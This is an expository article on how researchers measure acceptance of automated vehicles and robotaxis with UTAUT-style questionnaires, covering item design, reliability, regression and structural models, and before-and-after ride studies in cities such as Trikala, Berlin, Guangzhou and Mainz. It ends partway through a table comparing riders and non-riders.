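# Measuring acceptance of automated vehicles before and after people ride in them, and whether the method can track public acceptance of AI systems

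## Acceptance, intention and use: the concepts and the models

Researchers who study the acceptance of automated vehicles examine whether people are willing to ride in, own or share a road with vehicles that do all or most of the driving themselves under stated conditions, and why or why not. The vehicles include small driverless shuttles that link a station to an office campus, full-sized buses, private cars, and robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers on public roads. Most studies rely on questionnaires. Researchers give them to people who have only heard of the vehicles, to passengers who have just ridden in one, or to the same people before and after a ride. Many of the questions come from models that information-systems researchers built to explain why office workers adopted new software or didn't.

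### Who wants to know

Operators want to know whether people will board and come back. Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues reported on a full-sized automated bus in commercial service on a 22 km route in East Scotland in *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers' Views* (2025). They warned that weak early acceptance could leave such services without a sustainable market, and could even push bus passengers into private cars. A shift to cars concerns transport planners at least as much as operators.

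For governments, acceptance is partly a question of how to treat opposition. Schade and Schlag (2003), in *Acceptability of Transport Pricing Strategies*, asked whether politicians should ignore people who object to road charges and follow the experts, or let opinion polls decide. They recommended finding out why people object and adapting the measure. They added that experts tend to rate a risk by its probability and the extent of the damage, while laypeople bring other associations to it, and that people act on their perceptions even when these are inaccurate. An acceptance study records what people believe about a vehicle, whether or not they are right, so a high score is not evidence that the vehicle is safe.

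Regulators also have to consider people who will never ride in an automated vehicle. The Oslo peace research institute PRIO describes social acceptance as the degree to which a community accepts a new technology or merely tolerates it. A cyclist riding beside a robotaxi can do little more than tolerate it. In *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier work for mainly studying one group of users at a time, usually drivers or shuttle passengers, and wrote a questionnaire that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can answer too.

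### Driving, supervising or only riding

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but a human driver still watches the road at both levels. At Level 3 the system drives under stated conditions, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over within its limits, which may be a single route or a maximum speed. A Level 5 system would drive wherever a person could.

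The level of automation may matter less to passengers than one would expect. Fonzone and colleagues list a Level 3 tourist bus in Spain that carried up to 60 people at 11 km/h; their own Scottish bus was Level 4 and reached 80 km/h. Passengers on both only had to sit there. The owner of a Level 2 car has to supervise it, which is a different and perhaps more tiring experience. *Acceptability and Acceptance of Connected Automated Vehicles*, a 2021 literature review by Post, Veldstra and Ünal, cites a survey whose respondents expected fully automated driving to be easier than driving by hand, and partly automated driving to be harder. But in other surveys in the review, people liked a vehicle less the more automated it was, and most drivers wanted to keep some control over the pedals and the steering wheel.

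People who approve of a vehicle with an attendant on board may not approve of the same vehicle without one. One German shuttle in Fonzone and colleagues' list had no steering wheel or accelerator pedal, but it carried a safety operator who could intervene. In a Spanish trial with 1,062 respondents, women were more satisfied than men with the shuttle but more hesitant to ride in it alone.

### Attitude, trust, intention and use

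Surveys often use the word "acceptance" for four different things: attitude, trust, behavioural intention and use. In the models, attitude is a person's positive or negative feeling about doing something, in this case riding in the shuttle, rather than their opinion of shuttles in general. Post and colleagues define trust as the belief that the vehicle will function as intended and will not endanger its passengers or other road users. Behavioural intention is a person's statement, usually on a rating scale, that they plan or expect to ride. Use is the riding itself, which a trip log can record without a survey.

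Acceptance, intention and use can easily differ. A commuter may trust an automated shuttle completely but not intend to ride it because it doesn't go near her office. Someone who dislikes the shuttle may still ride it every day because the operator withdrew the old bus.

A questionnaire may not reveal such cases. Nordhoff (2020), in *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, ran a large online survey in many countries, in which respondents only imagined an automated vehicle. A single component, which Nordhoff called general acceptance, best explained their answers, and the items on usefulness contributed most to it. The answers of people who had physically experienced a vehicle fell into three components: the vehicle and its service, its effectiveness compared with existing transport, and the intention to use it. The respondents and settings differed, so the contrast is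 only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that people who have not ridden in an automated vehicle answer every question from one overall impression.

### Acceptability and acceptance

Transport researchers call a judgement made before experience "acceptability" and one made after it "acceptance". The usual source is Schade and Schlag (2003), whose definitions Nordhoff and colleagues quote. Acceptability is the judgement of a measure that does not yet exist, while acceptance covers "attitudes, including their behavioral responses, after the introduction of a measure".

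The measures they had in mind were road tolls. Stanta, Schade and Schlag, in *The feasibility of the road&park pricing to support the transport policies*, describe surveys of 952 motorists in Athens, Como, Dresden and Oslo in the winter of 1998–99, part of the European research project AFFORD. In Como, 85 percent of respondents found the strictest package unacceptable. It combined a cordon toll of 2 euros in the morning peak with higher parking charges and fuel taxes. The package was only a proposal, so the figure measures only acceptability.

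The AFFORD paper, however, defines acceptability as an affirmative attitude and acceptance as some kind of behaviour towards the object. The 2003 definition separates the two by time and counts attitudes as part of both. If a passenger rates a shuttle highly after riding it but never rides again, her rating shows acceptance of a sort under the 2003 definition but is an attitude under AFFORD's.

A toll begins for a whole city on one day, but a shuttle reaches people a few at a time, and many who live along its route will never board. For shuttles, "after introduction" and "after experience" therefore refer to different groups of people. Post and colleagues draw the line at personal experience, which suits vehicles better. They define acceptability as attitude or intention before experiencing the vehicle, and acceptance as attitude and behaviour afterwards. By that standard, most of the studies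 in their review measured acceptability. Nordhoff and colleagues observe that researchers typically write "acceptance" whether or not their respondents have ever been near an automated vehicle, so anyone comparing two acceptance figures has to check whether the respondents in each study had ridden in one.

### From reasoned action to UTAUT2

The models start from social psychology. In the theory of reasoned action, which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen set out in 1975, a person's behaviour follows from their intention. The intention follows from their attitude towards the behaviour and from the subjective norm, which is their perception that most people who matter to them think they should do it.

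Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, narrowed this to computers at work. His Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) is based on perceived usefulness, the degree to which a person believes a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use, the degree to which they believe using it would be free of effort. Ease of use correlated with current usage at 0.45 in one study and with future usage at 0.59 in another, and usefulness correlated with usage more strongly in both. Davis's regressions also suggested that ease of use affects usage largely by making a system seem more useful. In a 1989 comparison with 107 students learning a word processor, TAM explained 47 percent of the variance in the students' intentions to use it, compared with 32 percent for the theory of reasoned action.

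By 2003 researchers could choose among eight prominent rival models, with 32 constructs between them. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested all eight on 215 employees of four organisations that were introducing new software. Employees filled in the questionnaire just after training, then one month and three months after the system went live, and system logs recorded use for six months. The eight models explained between 17 and 53 percent of the variance in intention. The researchers built the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) from what the models had in common, and it explained 69 percent in the same data and 70 percent in two new organisations. UTAUT has four main constructs, plus four moderators (gender, age, experience, and whether use is voluntary) that strengthen or weaken their effects.

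Two results from that study matter for passenger surveys. Where use was voluntary, the TAM coefficient linking ease of use to intention fell from 0.22 after training to 0.03 a month later, while the coefficient for usefulness stayed between 0.55 and 0.61. If passengers resemble those employees, ease of use will affect their intention in a survey at the shuttle door but hardly at all a month later. The second result concerns attitude, which UTAUT leaves out. Just after training, attitude had a coefficient of 0.55 in the theory of reasoned action but only 0.04 in a hybrid model that also contained usefulness. Venkatesh and colleagues concluded that the link from attitude to intention was spurious and that beliefs about usefulness and effort produced both attitude and intention.

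UTAUT was a model of employees, who do not pay for their software and seldom choose it for fun. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012), in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, adapted it to consumers by adding hedonic motivation, price value and habit. The 2003 study had filed enjoyment under attitude and dropped it, so UTAUT2, as they called the new model, brought part of attitude back. Its seven constructs, with examples from a driverless shuttle, are these:

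- Performance expectancy is the degree to which using a technology will bring benefits in some activity, as when a passenger expects the shuttle to get her from the station to work sooner than walking.
- Effort expectancy is the degree of ease in using it, such as whether a newcomer can find the stop and choose a destination with no driver to ask.
- Social influence is the extent to which a person perceives that people important to them think they should use it, as when a daughter urges her father to take the shuttle to the clinic.
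- Facilitating conditions are the resources and support that a person perceives to be available, for instance a ramp, a stop close to home, or a remote operator who answers the intercom.
- Hedonic motivation is the fun or pleasure of using it, which would bring someone aboard for a lap of the route with no errand to run.
- Price value is the trade-off a person makes between the benefits and the monetary cost, such as whether a two-euro fare is worth an 800-metre walk saved.
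- Habit is the extent to which people act automatically because of learning, as with a commuter who leaves the train and boards the shuttle without considering the bus.

Two of UTAUT2's seven factors, price value and habit, fit trials badly. Some trials are free, so passengers have no price to weigh, and nobody has a shuttle habit before a first ride. Venkatesh and colleagues had a similar problem with habit when they tested the model in a survey of mobile internet use in Hong Kong. Of the 2,220 people who answered both rounds, they kept the 1,512 who already used the service, because the others could not answer questions about habit. The original test of UTAUT2 therefore describes only current users, and its figures may not hold for people who have never ridden.

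The same study shows how much of the fit depends on the moderators, which in UTAUT2 are age, gender and experience.

| Variance explained | Intention, direct effects only | Intention, with moderators | Use, direct effects only | Use, with moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTAUT | 35% | 56% | 26% | 40% |
| UTAUT2 | 44% | 74% | 35% | 52% |

Venkatesh and colleagues reviewed earlier UTAUT research and found that most studies used only some of the constructs and tended to drop the moderators. A vehicle study that does the same is more fairly compared with the 44 percent figure than with the often-quoted 74 percent.

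The models also leave out a relationship that matters for vehicles. As Nordhoff and colleagues point out, they don't link trust or perceived safety to intention. The 2003 study tested a meeting tool, a database, a portfolio analyser and accounting software, none of which could injure its user. Vehicle researchers commonly add trust and safety themselves, and such additions can change which construct predicts intention most strongly. With the UTAUT constructs, Nordhoff found that hedonic motivation, or enjoyment, was the strongest predictor of the intention to use shuttles, ahead of performance expectancy and social influence. In a further analysis that included compatibility, the fit between the vehicle and a person's existing travel needs and routines, compatibility was the strongest. Novelty may also partly explain why enjoyment ranked first in the earlier analysis, since in the Hong Kong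 data enjoyment mattered most to younger men with little experience of the technology.

### Intention stands between belief and use

Leaving the moderators aside, UTAUT2 amounts to two equations, in which the letters are weights that researchers estimate from the data:

*Intention* = a₁ performance expectancy + a₂ effort expectancy + a₃ social influence + a₄ facilitating conditions + a₅ hedonic motivation + a₆ price value + a₇ habit + error

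*Use* = b₁ intention + b₂ facilitating conditions + b₃ habit + error

A study that ends with a questionnaire after the ride can estimate only the first equation. It may show very well which beliefs go with a stated intention to ride again, but it doesn't test whether that intention leads to a second ride. Facilitating conditions and habit also enter the second equation directly, so even a perfect measure of intention would not be enough to predict how much people use the vehicle. In the AFFORD diagram that Stanta and colleagues reproduce, a box between intention and behaviour represents the situation and the opportunities it offers to act on the intention. Many shuttle passengers have no such opportunity, because the trial ends and the shuttle is withdrawn. According to the summary by Fonzone and colleagues, intention alone did not strongly predict actual use of a Swedish shuttle that kept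 running. Nordhoff recommended that future work follow acceptance over time and combine self-reports with vehicle usage data.

Vehicle studies have an advantage over efforts to track public acceptance of other AI systems, because researchers know when a passenger takes her first ride. They can question her beforehand, observe the ride, note whether the vehicle brakes hard, and question her again afterwards, much as the software studies of 2003 arranged their questionnaires around a training day. First contact with other AI systems is seldom so easy to identify. A person may have used a chatbot for years, or have applied for a loan without knowing that a scoring model contributed to the decision, so researchers have no obvious moment to ask the "before" questions.

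## Writing the questionnaire and fitting the model

Researchers can't observe beliefs such as trust or performance expectancy directly, so they write several statements that a person who holds the belief should agree with, ask people to rate each one, and infer the belief from the ratings. Madigan, Louw and colleagues used this method in *What influences the decision to use automated public transport?* (2017). They surveyed 315 people who had ridden at least once in the automated vehicles in Trikala, Greece. Six vehicles ran through the city centre on a dedicated lane at about 13 km/h, with an operator on board.

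### Writing the items

The Trikala questionnaire used the project's name for the vehicles, ARTS (automated road transport systems). It measured enjoyment with three statements: "Using ARTS is fun", "Using ARTS is entertaining" and "Using ARTS is enjoyable". One of the items on social influence was "People who are important to me think that I should use ARTS", and one on intention was "If ARTS become available permanently, I plan to use it". Passengers rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

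A single statement would be a poor measure because people interpret words differently. A passenger who enjoyed the trip may still disagree that it was "fun" if they think the word is for fairground rides. Averaging the answers to three statements partly cancels out these differences.

Some constructs are hard to turn into a question that passengers can answer. For *A structural equation modeling approach for the acceptance of driverless automated shuttles*, Nordhoff, Malmsten and colleagues (2021) questioned 340 people after they rode a shuttle at an office campus in Berlin. Three items asked passengers what other people in their lives thought about their using such shuttles, and between 310 and 316 passengers answered each one. An item placed among those three, about sharing the shuttle with fellow travellers, was answered by 331. Some passengers probably left the three items blank because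 their friends and relatives had no opinion on automated shuttles.

The Berlin scale had six points and no midpoint, so an undecided passenger had to lean one way or the other. A mean of 3.7 is close to neutral in Berlin but clearly positive in Trikala. The wording also varies between studies, because the original UTAUT items were about office software and every vehicle study has to adapt them. Nordhoff and colleagues warn that an item may no longer measure what it was meant to if researchers change its meaning too much.

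### Reliability and the factor model

Researchers first check whether the items for one construct go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items, *k*, and with the average correlation between them, *r*. In its standardised form:

*α* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Three items with an average correlation of 0.72 give an alpha of 2.16 / 2.44, or 0.885, which was the value for effort expectancy in Trikala. By convention alpha should be at least 0.70, and all six Trikala scales met that threshold. But a researcher can get a high alpha by asking the same question three times, and asking whether something is "fun", "entertaining" and "enjoyable" comes close to that.

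A factor model then tests whether each item belongs with its own construct and not with another. It treats every answer as the sum of two parts:

*Answer* = *loading* × *construct* + *error*

A standardised loading of 0.8 means the construct accounts for 64 percent (0.8²) of the variation in answers to an item. Researchers usually delete items that have low loadings or load on the wrong construct.

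These deletions can change what a construct means. Madigan and colleagues deleted four of their 20 items. One was "Using the ARTS will help me reach my destination more quickly", which loaded on both performance expectancy and social influence. Without it, the Trikala measure of performance expectancy contains nothing about speed. In Berlin, Nordhoff and colleagues deleted six items with loadings below 0.6. One, "I would feel safe without any type of supervision", had the lowest average agreement in the questionnaire, 2.92 out of 6. Another was about planning to give up one's own car. The remaining items on trust and intention were easier to agree with, which the names of the constructs don't show.

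The same thing happened in the largest of the three studies, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026). Saravanos fitted a UTAUT2 model to answers about Level 3 cars from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries. He deleted the item about doing other things while the car drives itself because its loading was 0.655, although being able to do other things may well be the main reason to buy such a car.

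### Path coefficients and explained variance

The original UTAUT has the same two equations as UTAUT2, but without enjoyment, price value and habit. Nordhoff, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Interrelationships among predictors of automated vehicle acceptance*, say that intention in this model depends on performance expectancy, effort expectancy, social influence and facilitating conditions, and that use depends on intention and facilitating conditions.

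Madigan and colleagues leave facilitating conditions out of the first equation in their summary of UTAUT, but vehicle studies commonly include them there. The studies in Trikala, Berlin and the 17 countries estimated only the first equation because none of them recorded later use.

Each weight in these equations, written β, is a path coefficient. In standardised form, it is the difference in predicted intention, in standard deviations, between two people who are one standard deviation apart on that belief and equal on all the others. For enjoyment in Trikala, the coefficient was 0.37. Enjoyment and intention both had a standard deviation of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, so a passenger who scored 0.74 points higher on enjoyment than another, and the same on the other beliefs, would have a predicted intention about 0.27 points higher. The coefficient describes a difference between people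 and doesn't show that making the ride more enjoyable would raise anyone's intention.

R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in intention that the equation accounts for. Madigan and colleagues' equation had an R² of 0.586. Guessing the average intention for every passenger would have given a typical error of 0.74 points, and using the equation reduced it to about 0.48.

Madigan and colleagues averaged the items for each construct and put the averages into an ordinary regression. A structural equation model estimates the factor model and the regression together and can also include paths between the beliefs, such as one from effort expectancy to performance expectancy. Nordhoff and colleagues reanalysed the Trikala answers with such a model in a 2020 paper.

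| | Trikala, regression | Trikala, structural model | Berlin, UTAUT only | Berlin, with additions | 17 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 315 | 315 | 340 | 340 | 18,603 |
| Answered after | a ride | a ride | a ride | a ride | a written description |
| Enjoyment | 0.37 | 0.48 | – | – | 0.19 |
| Performance expectancy | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.19 n.s. | 0.38 |
| Social influence | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 n.s. | −0.05 n.s. | 0.33 |
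| Facilitating conditions | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 n.s. | 0.08 n.s. | 0.03 |
| Effort expectancy | −0.01 n.s. | −0.23 n.s. | 0.15 n.s. | 0.08 n.s. | 0.05 |
| Compatibility | – | – | – | 0.28 | – |
| Trust | – | – | – | 0.18 | – |
| Willingness to share | – | – | – | 0.18 | – |
| Variance explained in intention | 59% | 72% | 40% | 49% | 83% |

Here "n.s." means that the coefficient was not statistically significant, and a dash means that the model did not include the construct.

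### Trikala: two analyses of the same answers

Enjoyment was the strongest predictor in both analyses. Passengers who found the vehicles easy to use (effort expectancy) were much more likely to say that they would use them again, with a correlation of 0.59, but the regression coefficient for effort expectancy was practically zero. These passengers also tended to find the vehicles enjoyable and useful, and to feel that they had the knowledge and resources to use them. Effort expectancy correlated with those three beliefs at between 0.66 and 0.69, so it added almost nothing to the prediction once the regression included them.

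Madigan and colleagues suggested that future studies could leave effort expectancy out. In the reanalysis, however, ease of use appears to raise intention indirectly, by making the vehicle seem more useful. Multiplying the two paths, 0.66 and 0.37, gives an indirect effect of 0.24. But the direct path was −0.23, so the total effect was again close to zero. Ease of use is unlikely to put people off, and a model with predictors this closely correlated can easily produce a meaningless negative coefficient.

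Much of the rise in explained variance from 59 to 72 percent probably comes from the change in method. Both analyses used the same 315 people and the same 16 items, though the reanalysis added a few predictors, such as car use. An average of three ratings contains random error, which weakens its correlation with anything else. A structural equation model estimates what the correlation would be without that error. A rough version of this correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. For enjoyment and intention in Trikala, this gives 0.68 / √(0.867 × 0.895), or 0.77, which raises their shared variance from 46 to 60 percent without adding any information about the passengers.

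Nordhoff and colleagues also fitted a second structural model to the Trikala data, adding terms for the interaction between social influence and "technology savviness". It explained 86 percent of the variance in intention (R²), more than the first model, but fitted the data badly. It scored 0.66 on the comparative fit index, which shows how well a model reproduces the correlations among all the measures. Their threshold was 0.90, and the first model scored 0.96. Their conclusion that tech-savvy people rely less on their social networks comes from the second model, so the evidence for it is weak.

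Raw answers also need checking for impossible values. In the same dataset, passengers reported using a car up to 22 days a week and public transport up to 85. The paper doesn't mention correcting these values, and it reports that car users were less inclined to use the shuttles, with a coefficient of −0.16.

### Berlin: how one predictor displaces another

The Berlin shuttle carried up to 12 people at no more than 13 km/h, with a steward on board. Nordhoff and colleagues first fitted a model with the four UTAUT constructs, and performance expectancy was the only significant predictor. They then added trust, willingness to share the vehicle with strangers, compatibility with existing travel, and trialability (the chance to try something before adopting it). The last two come from Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. The coefficient for performance expectancy fell from 0.489 to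 0.186 and was no longer significant. Compatibility now had the largest coefficient, 0.280.

The published correlations show how this can happen. Performance expectancy correlated with intention at 0.55, compatibility correlated with intention at 0.50, and the two correlated with each other at 0.59. In a regression with performance expectancy as the only predictor, its standardised coefficient is simply the correlation, 0.55. With compatibility as a second predictor it becomes:

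β = (0.55 − 0.59 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.59²) = 0.39

Compatibility has a coefficient of 0.27, and R² rises only from 0.30 to 0.35. The coefficient for performance expectancy drops by almost a third, even though the passengers' answers are the same, because the two constructs overlap and the regression divides the shared part between them. Adding more constructs that overlap with usefulness would divide it further.

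The Berlin result does not show that usefulness is unimportant to passengers, because usefulness overlaps with compatibility. Commuters will naturally call the shuttle useful if it fits their journey. Compatibility may be a cause of perceived usefulness, or the compatibility questions may just be a more concrete way of asking about it. Nordhoff and colleagues recognise the overlap and suggest examining whether researchers could merge the two.

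The ranking of the predictors is also less certain than it looks. Nordhoff and colleagues call trust the second-strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.180, but the non-significant coefficient for performance expectancy was slightly larger. The fact that only one of the two is significant doesn't show that they differ. Neither shuttle study tested enjoyment against compatibility. The Berlin model did not measure enjoyment, and Madigan and colleagues deleted their one item on compatibility with other transport because it loaded on enjoyment.

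### Seventeen countries: a high R² and little separation

The 17-country data came from L3Pilot, a European project that surveyed members of online panels in 2019 and 2020. Respondents read a description of a Level 3 car and then rated statements about it. According to *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars* (de Winter and Nordhoff, 2022), no such cars were on the road at the time, so the survey measured acceptability.

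Saravanos's model explains 82.7 percent of the variance in intention, more than any of the well-fitting shuttle models. This is a reason for suspicion, because a model can easily "explain" intention if the beliefs are almost the same thing as intention. Saravanos checked whether the constructs were distinct with a ratio that compares the correlations between items of different constructs with those between items of the same construct. A value of 1 would mean that the items do not distinguish the two constructs. The ratio with intention was 0.966 for performance expectancy, 0.950 for social influence and 0.924 for enjoyment, all above the strict limit of 0.90. Saravanos accepts that the answers may partly reflect a general liking for such cars, and advises caution about small differences between the coefficients.

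The ranking of the predictors calls for the same caution. *Gauging Public Acceptance of Conditionally Automated Vehicles in the United States* (Saravanos, Pissadaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier survey of 9,118 drivers in eight European countries, enjoyment was the strongest predictor, followed by social influence and then performance expectancy. The 17-country model reverses this order, even though the questions were similar and concerned the same kind of car. Drivers outside Europe may care more about usefulness, but Saravanos fitted one model to all the countries together, which cannot show whether they do. Predictors that overlap this much can also change rank for small reasons.

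Saravanos also reports that social influence had by far the largest total effect on intention, 0.825, once the indirect paths were included. That figure depends on the assumption that other people's approval makes a car seem more useful and enjoyable. People who like the idea of the car may equally assume that their friends would approve. Answers collected at a single point in time cannot separate these two effects.

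Saravanos also tested how well the model predicted answers it had not been fitted to, a check that few acceptance studies report. The model's prediction error was 0.676, much lower than the 1.148 from guessing the average but slightly higher than the 0.649 from a plain linear benchmark without the model's structure.

### Adding constructs for vehicles

There are good reasons to add constructs to UTAUT. Madigan and colleagues used performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence to explain intentions at two earlier trials, in La Rochelle and Lausanne, and accounted for only 22 percent of the variance. In Trikala, they added enjoyment and facilitating conditions and accounted for 59 percent. The cities and the items had also changed, so the new constructs may not account for the whole increase, but enjoyment was clearly worth measuring.

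Trust and perceived safety, the usual additions, are hard to separate. The L3Pilot questionnaire combines them into one construct, and findings on their effects differ. In their proposal for a standard instrument, Nordhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which perceived safety affected the use of partly automated cars only through trust, and other studies in which it affected intention directly. They put trust and perceived safety at the bottom of a pyramid of needs, below efficiency, comfort and pleasure, social influence, and well-being. They hypothesize that people attend to the higher needs once the lower ones are met, but they have not yet tested this order.

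The multi-level model on automated vehicle acceptance (MAVA) includes many more factors. Nordhoff and other researchers built it in 2019 from a review of 124 studies. It combines evaluations of the vehicle, such as usefulness and comfort, with characteristics of the person, such as an interest in new technology. It helps researchers notice what a questionnaire has left out. In the Berlin paper, Nordhoff and colleagues used it to show that only 10 of the 124 studies had examined compatibility and none had examined trialability. MAVA is much less practical as a model to estimate, because each added factor requires several more questionnaire items and overlaps with the factors already included.

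De Winter and Nordhoff argue against this growth. They took 41 items from the L3Pilot survey, covering usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, social influence, trust, privacy and intention, and looked for the smallest number of factors that would account for the answers. One factor accounted for 55 percent of the variance, and none of the others for more than 4 percent. They could also extract six interpretable factors, but these had correlations with one another between 0.54 and 0.82. Scores on the factor for ease of use and facilitating conditions were lower among older people (−0.12), but the factor's coefficient became positive (0.09) when they used it with two of the other factors to predict age. They doubt that such coefficients mean anything, and ask researchers to show that their constructs are distinct before building models from them.

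Their criticism applies less strongly to passengers. They expect the general factor to shrink when people judge a product they have already encountered. The Trikala passengers' beliefs correlated with one another at 0.33 to 0.69, which is high but leaves some room for separate opinions. The predictors added in the Berlin study raised explained variance by about nine percentage points, but R² normally rises with any added predictor, and the study did not test its model on new passengers.

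Individual items can also be useful even if the constructs aren't, because an operator can act on the answers without knowing the path coefficient for trust. For example, Berlin passengers rated supervision from an external control room as more important than a steward on board, at 4.81 against 3.85 out of 6.

### Beliefs and intention in one sitting

In all these surveys, people rated their beliefs and their intention within a few minutes of each other, on the same screen and usually on the same scale. Anything that affects all their ratings, such as a good mood, a habit of agreeing, a wish to please the staff or a hurry to finish, will make the beliefs and the intention correlate even if they are barely related.

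Suppose a belief and an intention truly correlate at 0.30, and a shared influence of this kind, unrelated to either, accounts for 30 percent of the variance in each score. The observed correlation is then 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.51, so the belief appears to explain 26 percent of the variance in intention instead of the true 9 percent.

De Winter and Nordhoff found signs of this in the L3Pilot data. The general factor accounted for 60.0 percent of the variance among respondents who finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes, and 48.6 percent among those who took more than 20 minutes. Hasty answering therefore explains part of the general factor, but probably not most of it. De Winter and Nordhoff add that the issue may be more philosophical than practical, because a readiness to tick "agree" could itself be a trait that resembles acceptance. It does matter for forecasting passenger numbers,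 however, since people who agree with everything in a questionnaire may not board a shuttle any more often than others do.

Overlapping items cause a similar problem. The Berlin measure of willingness to share kept only two items, and the one with the higher loading was "I intend to share an automated shuttle with around 6–8 fellow travelers". That item states an intention to use the shuttle, so the model used one intention to predict another. In the L3Pilot questionnaire, "I would recommend a conditionally automated car to others" counts as social influence, although it records the respondent's own opinion. A researcher can catch most of these cases before the survey starts by shuffling the items and asking a colleague to sort them into constructs.

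Measuring beliefs and intention at different times removes some of the influences they share. If passengers report their beliefs at the stop and their intention a week later, a passing mood or a rush to catch a train no longer affects both answers, though a lasting habit of agreeing with survey statements still will. The researcher loses the people who do not reply the second time, and has to keep the wording constant between waves.

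Varying the answer format between questions helps with respondents' habit of agreeing. Passengers could rate their beliefs on an agreement scale and then write down how many shuttle trips they expect to make in the next seven days, or choose between the shuttle and the existing bus at stated fares and waiting times. Negatively worded items are a less certain remedy. De Winter and Nordhoff left out four items about worries because these correlated only weakly with the rest. The four items would otherwise have formed a separate factor, possibly just because of their negative wording.

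Taking the outcome from records is the most thorough remedy, because response style cannot affect a trip log. In the worked example, an outcome free of the shared influence would correlate with the belief score at about 0.25, slightly below the true 0.30, because the belief score still contains that influence. The explained variance will be well below the 17-country model's 83 percent, but it will be more accurate.

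Comparing stated intentions with records of use also requires an intention specific enough to check. Of the three intention items in Trikala, only "I intend to use ARTS again during the demonstration period" specifies a period. To check whether passengers rode again in that period, the researchers would have had to link each questionnaire to a travel card or a phone. They collected the answers anonymously, as did the team in Berlin, so researchers who want to make this link have to ask passengers for consent before they start the questionnaire.

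## Timing the measurement: before, during and after a ride

The passengers in Trikala and Berlin each answered one questionnaire, after a ride, so their answers can't show whether riding changed what they believed. To measure a change, researchers can question the same people before and after a ride, question different people at the two times, or ask passengers afterwards what they used to think. Even then, a score can rise for reasons other than the ride, as a study of robotaxi passengers in Guangzhou shows.

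### The same people before and after: Guangzhou

For *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave 30 people their first ride in an automated vehicle. Before and after the ride, participants answered questions on trust and on willingness to use robotaxis. The 20 men and 10 women were between 18 and 36 years old, and 10 of the 30 did not drive. The car was a commercial Pony.ai robotaxi with no safety driver. Each participant sat in the rear left seat for about 40 minutes while the car covered 15 km of public roads outside rush hour. One experimenter sat in the front passenger seat and another beside the participant.

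Questioning the same people twice is efficient because subtracting one score from the other removes lasting differences between people, such as how trusting they generally are. Among 30 people, trust, the average of six items on a 7-point scale, rose by 0.74 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13), a rise that chance alone is unlikely to produce. Among the 20 drivers alone, the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

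Wang and colleagues' second measure, which they call "willingness to pay", is mostly about use. One of its four items is "I am willing to use autonomous ride-hailing to get around", and only two mention price. Men's scores rose by 0.69 points (95 percent interval 0.23 to 1.15). The published test statistics imply that the women's average changed little, though with only ten women the margin of error is about half a point either way.

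The difference between men and women was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the evidence for it is weaker than if gender had been the only characteristic tested. Wang and colleagues began with a model in which the effect of the ride could vary with nine characteristics (gender, age, driving licence, knowledge of automated vehicles and five personality traits), then removed terms step by step. Even if none of the nine mattered, nine independent tests would have a 37 percent chance of giving at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. An operator should look for the same gap in a new sample before planning around it.

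The trust result has a different problem, because the wording of four of the six items changed between the two questionnaires. "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle" became "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle", and "I would trust the decisions of an AV in most situations" became "I trusted" them. On these items, participants made predictions before the ride and afterward reported on a ride that had just gone well. A participant could honestly answer 4 the first time and 6 the second without changing her mind about how safe she would feel in another robotaxi on a wet night.

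The other two items, about refusing to ride in complex traffic or terrible weather, kept their wording. Wang and colleagues report only the average of all six. If the two unchanged items did not move, a rise of 1.11 points in each of the other four would produce the 0.74-point rise in the average. The willingness items also kept their wording, and their scores rose only among men. This suggests that the rewording may explain part of the rise in trust, although real changes in trust and willingness can also differ. A better questionnaire would include "I would feel safe on my next ride" both before and after the ride, and add "I felt safe on this ride" as a separate item afterwards.

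The rides were also unusually favourable. Every car ran smoothly, and nobody rode alone. Participants may have assumed that two researchers would not keep getting into a dangerous car. Wang and colleagues mention both limits and suggest studying real failures and people riding alone. They also suggest that companies offer free or discounted first rides. Their result gives some support to that idea for cars that run without trouble, but it doesn't show how trust changes when a car stops in the middle of a junction with one person inside.

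### Different people before and after: Mainz

Bernhard, Oberfeld and colleagues (2020), in *User acceptance of automated public transport*, surveyed 942 people in a pedestrian area at one end of a driverless minibus's test route in Mainz, Germany, in August 2018. The minibus, called EMMA, carried up to 11 people along 600 metres of riverside road at no more than 15 km/h. Rides were free, and an operator on board could take over. The researchers gave a short questionnaire to the 578 people who had not yet ridden and a longer one to the 364 who had, whom they tried to catch as they got off. Each person could take part only once.

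With this design, researchers don't need names to match two questionnaires, nobody drops out, and the first questionnaire can't influence answers to the second. But any difference between the averages may come from differences between the people in each group. The table shows the five items that both groups answered on a 7-point scale. The intervals are calculated from the published means and standard deviations, assuming that everyone answered every item.

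| Statement about automated public transport | Had not ridden | Had ridden | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will become an important part of public transport | 5.42 | 5.49 | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.26) |
| Will help me reach destinations better | 4.36 | 4.48 | 0.12 (−0.07 to 0.31) |
| Is safer than conventional public transport | 4.29 | 4.61 | 0.32 (0.13 to 0.51) |
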